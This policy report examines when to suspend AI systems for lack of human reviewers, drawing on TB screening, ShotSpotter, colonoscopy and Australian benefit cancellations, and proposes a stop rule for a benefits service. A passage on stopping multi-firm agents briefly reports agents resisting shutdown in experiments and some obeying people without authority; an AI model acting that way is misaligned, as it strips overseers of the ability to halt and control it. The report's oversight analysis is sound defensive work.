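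Detection rates also differ between groups of patients. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* cites rates of 86% to 91%, while *Symptom-agnostic endpoints in tuberculosis vaccine efficacy trials* cites a review that found 62% when people without symptoms were included. At a clinic in Mozambique for people with advanced HIV, the software missed 58 of 116 TB cases, according to Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*. TB often looks unusual on these patients' X-rays, or doesn't show at all.

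A TB screening programme in Manila had a safeguard against missed cases that didn't require a radiologist. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes how anyone with TB symptoms had a sputum test, whatever score the software gave. This wouldn't help people without symptoms if the software missed their TB.

Switching off the software for lack of radiologists would therefore probably do more harm than good in adult screening, as long as sputum tests are available and somebody has checked the software on similar patients. The case for keeping it on is much weaker for children, and for HIV clinics where staff would treat a low score as an all-clear. Nguyen and colleagues also find little evidence so far on whether AI screening helps patients survive or recover, so even here *b* is partly a guess.

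### Safety mechanisms that act before anyone can approve

Some safety mechanisms have to act faster than a person can. If automatic braking waited two seconds for approval, a car travelling at 50 km/h would go about another 28 metres. OMB accepts in M-25-21 that human approval isn't practicable for an AI safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, but it still requires agencies to decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate.

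The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows the danger of relying on a person to intervene in an emergency. US investigators reported that the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour. It relied on the safety driver to act, but the software wasn't designed to alert her.

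Oversight of such a mechanism means testing it beforehand, studying its records and recalling it if it malfunctions. Nobody catches an error as it happens, so *q* is close to zero in the moment. If the engineers who study the records are away for a week, the brakes are about as safe as they were the week before, and switching them off would only remove protection. A longer absence matters more, because a fault introduced by a software update could go unnoticed.

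A deployer could stretch this exception by calling almost any automatic action a safety mechanism. A bank might need to stop a suspicious transfer within seconds, but that doesn't justify freezing the customer's account for a month. The exception should cover only the action that can't wait, and a person should review anything that continues afterwards.

### How good is the fallback?

Whether suspending an AI system reduces harm depends partly on the errors people make without it, though those who want to suspend a system sometimes compare it with an ideal human decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an estimate that doctors in American outpatient clinics make diagnostic errors affecting about 5% of adults each year, or 12 million people. In the European hiring and lending experiment, professionals working without AI were also biased. OMB requires an impact assessment to compare a system's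 expected benefit with the agency's existing process and to cover the potential effects of not using AI.

There is little direct evidence on what happens when an organisation suspends AI for lack of oversight. The closest comparisons are cases where people lost tools for other reasons, and the results are less alarming than one might expect.

In September 2024, Chicago switched off ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerted police to suspected gunfire. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reports that police response times fell across the city over the next six months, and fell faster where the sensors had been. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* puts the average improvement in those areas at 4.2 minutes. Critics of the shutdown had warned of slower police responses and more violent crime. Shortly before the shutdown,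 University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) had argued that ShotSpotter helped gunshot victims get first aid quickly.

The alerts may have taken scarce police officers away from other calls. A researcher interviewed in Capitol Fax's *Does ShotSpotter slow down response to 911 calls?* (2024) found that after ShotSpotter was introduced, officers took about two minutes longer to reach people who called 911. An estimate of *b* based only on faster responses to gunfire would have left out this delay.

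SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause, and that this one leaves out gunfire nobody reports. The "before" period also included the summer, when police are often busier. The figures are evidence against the prediction that responses would slow down, but they don't show whether some shooting victims died because help came later.

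Italy suddenly and temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two business days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 developers in Italy and other European countries, found that the effects depended on experience. It also notes that people can get around a sudden ban with VPNs, which hide a user's location, but that this disrupts their work too.

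*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that research on the ban found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of work, though developers closed fewer issues. Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. The research covered only a short period, so it's a poor guide to what happens when staff lose a tool they have used for years.

### Can people still do the work?

Staff who have long relied on AI may be worse at the task than before it arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews an observational study of Polish doctors who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed between the two periods, so the study can't establish that AI caused the decline.

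*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the rate after AI was no better or worse than the rate before it. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

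The trial is reassuring about lost skill, but it was small, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The results for the less experienced group are compatible with a fall from 32% to roughly 27%. These doctors also lost the AI's help, so withdrawing a tool can immediately worsen results even if nobody's skills have declined.

A benefits office could check whether its caseworkers can still assess claims without the software by having them handle some files by hand every month. The office should include the time this takes in its budget for using AI. Otherwise, it may discover during a suspension that no one still working there remembers how to assess a claim by hand.

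### Abuse in both directions

A suspension rule gives power to whoever controls the reviewers. An official who dislikes a useful system could leave reviewer posts empty, then announce that the law requires a shutdown. At *b* = 30, this would save 2 per case and destroy 22. The dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how much an official can do by not asking for money.

Throttling limits this tactic, because an official who cuts half the reviewers stops only about half the work. To stop it all, the official would have to remove every reviewer, which is harder to pass off as an ordinary shortage. Allowing qualified reviewers from another agency to step in also helps, as does requiring the official to explain publicly why the posts are empty. These measures would do little against a legislature that openly decides to end a programme, but voters would at least know who made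 the decision.

The opposite abuse is to declare an emergency whenever review is inconvenient. Some exceptions are justified. In the TB programme, for example, insisting on a human reader could increase the overall risk. M-25-21 allows waivers on that ground. The chief AI officer who grants them can't delegate the decision to a subordinate, and must reconsider a waiver if conditions change significantly. But OMB also tells agencies to appoint this officer to "champion" their AI goals, which gives the officer a reason to grant waivers.

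Someone outside the agency would be a better judge of whether there is an emergency, as under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, where a regulator decides. An emergency should also concern harm to the people the system serves, and it should be temporary. An agency that has declared the same staffing emergency every month for a year has in effect adopted a policy of running without reviewers.

Both kinds of abuse are easier when the interested party supplies the numbers, because a deployer can exaggerate *b* and understate *p*, and an opponent can do the reverse. WHO reduced this problem by hiding the products' brand names from its experts and using X-rays the developers had never had access to. It approved six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by EATG, a European HIV patients' organisation.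 Nguyen and colleagues say that programmes should also test the software again after any substantial update. A benefits agency that says its system is too valuable to pause should likewise have independent evidence, and should collect it while it still has enough caseworkers to check the system's answers.

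## How should a suspension rule be written?

A suspension rule specifies in advance who may stop the software and on what evidence, in enough detail for a tired supervisor to follow. These questions are hard to settle once reviewers are unavailable, because the people left in charge are busy and some of them would rather keep the software running.

### What a rule has to settle

Perez, whose survey found few binding stop requirements in AI law, argues that stopping a machine depends on four things. Technical affordances cover which parts of a system somebody can interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects. Interruption authority is the power to order a stop, along with the procedure for contesting one. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies stopping. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts, for example whether a bystander's does as well as an engineer's.

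People can fail to stop a machine even when stopping it is easy. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, doing so takes no training, and the danger is visible. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

In a benefits office, the supplier may be able to change the software, while a director has the authority to order the change, a manager has the queue figures, and a claimant knows that the tax record belongs to somebody else. Unless a rule links their roles, each can wait for another to act.

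### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, for cases in which an AI system was stopped. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The coding covered whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved disagreements partly by rules set in advance and partly by personal judgement. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

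Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases (80%). Among the other 241, companies withdrew their own products in 76, regulators or governments intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Perez found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 cases. In 340 of them, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, something needed to stop the system was missing, and what was missing varied with the harm.

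| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending is a typical case of missing authority. Critics documented its flaws for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A benefits office is probably in a similar position, so giving someone authority to stop the software may matter more than building a better switch. For AI agents, by contrast, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

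The 80% figure isn't the failure rate of stops in general, because the database seldom includes stops that quietly prevent harm, and Perez didn't count products withdrawn after the harm was complete. The two models' classifications of what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their classifications of whether a stop had been possible matched in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 harder cases in which the classifications matched, and changed five of them.

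The finding about missing authority is even weaker. By convention, the coders treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and each model cited that convention in more than 320 of the 506 legal cases. A coder who attributed these cases to the lack of reliable filters instead would get a very different split. Some of this content causes economic harm, so even the first row of the table relates only loosely to systems like a benefits office's. None of the three main coding questions covered whether a required overseer was absent.

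### The parts of a rule and how each can fail

A suspension trigger should be a number that outsiders can check, such as files per qualified caseworker. The trigger fails if staff misread the number or stop collecting it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded but operators blamed the high pressure on a familiar fault, and the gas release killed four workers. A rule can at least treat a missing reading as a warning. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required a driver who had run over a warning charge on the track to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

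The grace period should begin when the shortage does. If it begins only when a manager confirms the shortage, the manager can extend it by delaying confirmation. Australia's employment department learned in September 2023 that its automated benefit cancellations might be unlawful, according to the news agency AAP, but its secretary took ten months to pause them.

Responses should be graded, from holding single decisions to suspending the system, and each step must cover every decision the fault affects. Australia's first pause on payment cancellations did not, and AAP reports that another 45 people lost payments automatically after it began. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that those cancellations were made under a different section of the law, and that the department paused cancellations under that section separately on 24 September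 2024.

A suspension rule must give somebody on duty the authority to stop the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a generic AI developer using published safety policies and laws. It found a named role that could widen a system's deployment but none that could narrow it, though companies may have such a role without disclosing it. California's refinery rules are a better model because any employee may recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

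People who trigger a stop also need protection from retaliation, and existing protections can be too narrow. California and Connecticut forbid frontier AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A caseworker who halts benefit terminations works for a different kind of employer and reports a different kind of harm.

A suspension rule must also keep the system safe after it stops. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train overnight above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine as railway instructions directed, which also cut off the supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A benefits system could fail similarly if a suspension cut off a daily signal that the payment software needed before it would pay anyone.

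The fallback has to work without the system it replaces. A fallback fails if caseworkers need the suspended software to open tax records. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI interruption. Perez also proposes that the regulator should have its own plan for working without the system it may need to stop.

People affected by a stop need to know what is happening. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw little or no response. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A vague letter about a hold could likewise lead claimants to think their allowance had ended. People already harmed may not know they have a claim. Australia's employment department, DEWR, is using its own data to find those most likely to be affected and invite them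 to apply for compensation.

A suspension rule should ensure that switching off the system doesn't destroy its records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states for an AI agent, so that nobody deletes its audit trail when revoking its access.

A restart test can be too narrow if it covers only lawfulness. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* made proof of lawfulness the condition for ending Australia's pause. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two kinds of decision, including cancellations for people who don't meet a reconnection requirement within four weeks. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*, says that there were more than 80,000 cancellations under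 these rules in the year before the pause. The centre and other members of the department's advisory group object that important questions remain unanswered and that the agencies lack the capacity to handle more calls. If they are right, the process could meet the lawfulness condition and still leave people unable to reach anyone about a mistake.

### Stopping an agent that several firms run

A benefits office that uses an AI agent may not be able to stop it alone, because different firms may run the agent's model, the program that turns the model's output into actions, and the tools that carry out those actions. Perez identifies six places to intervene.

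| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already sent |
| Access to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The model, and tool calls under way |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program, and tool calls under way |
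| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Actions already completed |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Actions already completed, possibly with damaged logs |

None of these stop mechanisms reverses a payment or recalls a letter. Many also depend on cooperation from other software. *Airlock* (2026) reports that under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the software that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Existing controls act on a single call, message or task and don't identify which other agents have already used a faulty result.

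An agent could also resist a stop. Researchers have produced this behaviour in contrived experiments, but Perez found only two real cases among the 1,213. Telling the agent to accept a stop isn't enough, so Perez recommends controls that work without its cooperation. The controls should also verify who is giving the order, because some agents have obeyed people who had no authority over them.

One such control is to revoke the agent's access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which revoking an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of any agents it had delegated work to. This would prevent new actions that need those credentials, but it would not undo earlier ones. Perez therefore also suggests a compulsory delay before certain actions become irreversible. For a benefits office, this could mean the payment system blocks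 any termination of benefits until a caseworker approves it, whatever the agent has sent.

How much the office can control depends on whose agents are involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents run by one organisation, which can act on all of them, from agents run by several organisations under shared rules and agents on the open internet with no central authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents maintain oversight across the whole chain. The EU AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, but Perez notes that the Act doesn't cover what they owe each other during a stop. An office would have to put those obligations in its contracts.

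### A rule for the benefits service

The imaginary state-wide service has 20 caseworkers who can properly review 480 files a day, and software that produces 1,200 recommendations. It could adopt this rule:

1. No termination takes effect until a trained caseworker with the power to reject it has reviewed the file and approved it. Silence never counts as approval. The payment contractor's system must refuse any termination without that approval.
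2. Each morning the duty supervisor enters the number of qualified caseworkers at work. The software may fill the review queue up to 24 files for each of them, or 480 for a team of 20. Until the supervisor enters a number, it may add nothing.
3. The software admits the largest suspected overpayments first but picks a tenth of the files at random. Ten files a day are tests with planted errors.
4. People keep their full allowance while their file is in the queue or waiting to enter it. The service may not reclaim money it paid because of its own delay, except after fraud. A recommendation that has waited 30 days lapses, and the software must check the records again.
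5. The software stops recommending terminations entirely if fewer than five qualified caseworkers are at work, if they catch fewer than 35 errors in a batch of 50 tests, or if any termination takes effect without approval. Reminders about missing documents continue.
6. Any caseworker may demand a stop. If the supervisor doesn't answer within an hour, the software stops. The service may not punish anyone for demanding or ordering a stop in good faith.
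7. During a stop, caseworkers finish the files in the queue and then choose cases by hand. Within one working day the service informs the supplier and the state ombudsman, and tells claimants that their payments will continue.
8. The service stores staffing counts, test results and the reasons for each stop where the software cannot alter them, and publishes them monthly.
9. Only the ombudsman may grant an exception. It may cover named accounts for up to five working days where waiting would cause serious harm, for example during organised identity theft, and the ombudsman may renew it once on new evidence.
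10. After a staffing stop, the software may restart once ten qualified caseworkers have been at work on five working days in a row. After a failed test, caseworkers must catch at least 40 of 50 new planted errors at their normal workload. After an unapproved termination, the supplier must fix the cause and show that none of 300 trial terminations gets through. The ombudsman's auditor checks the evidence in the last two cases. Every restart begins with a week at half volume.

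The morning count works like a licence that expires every night. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that would likewise stop working unless somebody renewed their authorisation. Without the limit on reclaiming overpayments, a claimant could build up a large debt during a hold merely because the service was short of staff.

A real agency would have to choose its own numbers, and each has drawbacks. Caseworkers who catch 80% of planted errors would score below 35 in about 3% of batches, which at one batch a week means a needless stop once or twice a year. Caseworkers who catch only 60% would score below 35 about 90% of the time. The restart test is stricter, but a weaker team could pass it by retaking it. A team that catches 70% has an 8% chance of reaching 40 on one attempt, and a better than even chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The auditor should therefore count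 every attempt.

The rule doesn't cover new applications, because holding those would leave applicants with nothing.

### One bad week

Suppose flu spreads through the office, starting with an empty queue on Monday.

| Day | Caseworkers at work | Capacity | Held from the day before | New files admitted | Files reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 480 | 0 | 480 | 420 |
| Tuesday | 15 | 360 | 60 | 300 | 360 |
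| Wednesday | 8 | 192 | 0 | 192 | 144 |
| Thursday | 4 | 96 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Friday | 12 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five caseworkers go home at midday on Monday, leaving 60 files unreviewed. Those files stay on hold overnight and take up space in Tuesday's queue. On Wednesday the duty supervisor is ill too, and nobody enters the staffing count until a deputy notices it is missing, so the caseworkers lose a quarter of their review time and 48 files wait overnight.

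Only four caseworkers are at work on Thursday, so the software stops recommending terminations. They review the 48 leftover files, reject four, and spend the rest of the day on cases they choose by hand. Twelve caseworkers are at work on Friday, but the software stays off because the service needs five such days in a row before restarting it. If the software could restart as soon as a fifth caseworker arrived, it might switch on and off all week.

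On Friday a claimant phones to say that her allowance didn't arrive, although a caseworker rejected the termination on Thursday. The supervisor discovers that an update the payment contractor installed on Wednesday disabled the approval check. All 48 leftover terminations took effect that night, so Thursday's stop came too late. The service restores the four wrongly ended allowances, covers any late rent or bank charges, and corrects the other 44 cases, in which payments ended a day early. The restart now also depends on the 300 trial terminations. A daily trial termination without approval would have exposed the fault sooner, so the service adds one to the rule.

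Over the week, caseworkers reviewed 972 of the 3,600 recommendations that the software made before it stopped. The roughly 2,600 that never entered the queue include about 210 mistaken ones, and those claimants keep their money. The other 2,400 claimants are no longer entitled, and paying them costs about $720,000 for each month of delay. Flu explains only a small part of the backlog, because even with full attendance from Monday to Wednesday, the 20 caseworkers would have left 2,160 recommendations waiting. The stop also delays any savings from recommendations the software would have made on Thursday and Friday.

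### Numbers or judgement, machines or people?

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that a manager with a stake in the decision can't easily argue them away. Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, the deployer decides whether it has reason to suspend, even though it benefits from carrying on. Counting caseworkers leaves much less to interpret, just as Oregon's judges mostly needed to count days. A fixed number also lets a junior supervisor stop the software without accusing anyone.

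Case-by-case judgement can deal with problems that nobody thought to measure. Suppose all 20 caseworkers are at work and they caught 45 of the last 50 planted errors, so neither measure is close to the threshold for suspension. If a caseworker notices that the software has begun to flag people who recently changed their surname, the software should still stop. Perez describes a similar danger in an AI assistant that drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps, none of which would justify a stop by itself.

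The rule for the benefits service lets people on duty stop the software before a threshold is reached, but not keep it running past one, because a needless stop costs the treasury money while claimants are still paid. The same rule would suit tuberculosis screening poorly, since a needless stop could leave patients undiagnosed. A rule for screening should also let an independent official postpone a stop.

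Automatic triggers work when no overseer is present, which is when the rule is needed. People also hesitate when they are present. Perez cites research which found that pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although their rules required them to.

People can notice when the automatic checks themselves are wrong. In the bad week, a claimant detected the 48 unapproved terminations that every counter missed. Ghanem argues that people should keep last-resort authority to halt automated software security, because every check inside the loop may be compromised. Ghanem proposes judging how much a system may do alone by the consequences of the action, how reversible and urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to attack.

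On those criteria, software can safely hold a termination by itself, since a caseworker can release it the next day with little harm done. A person should decide whether to restart after seeing the evidence, because claimants can lose their income before anyone notices that a restart was premature.
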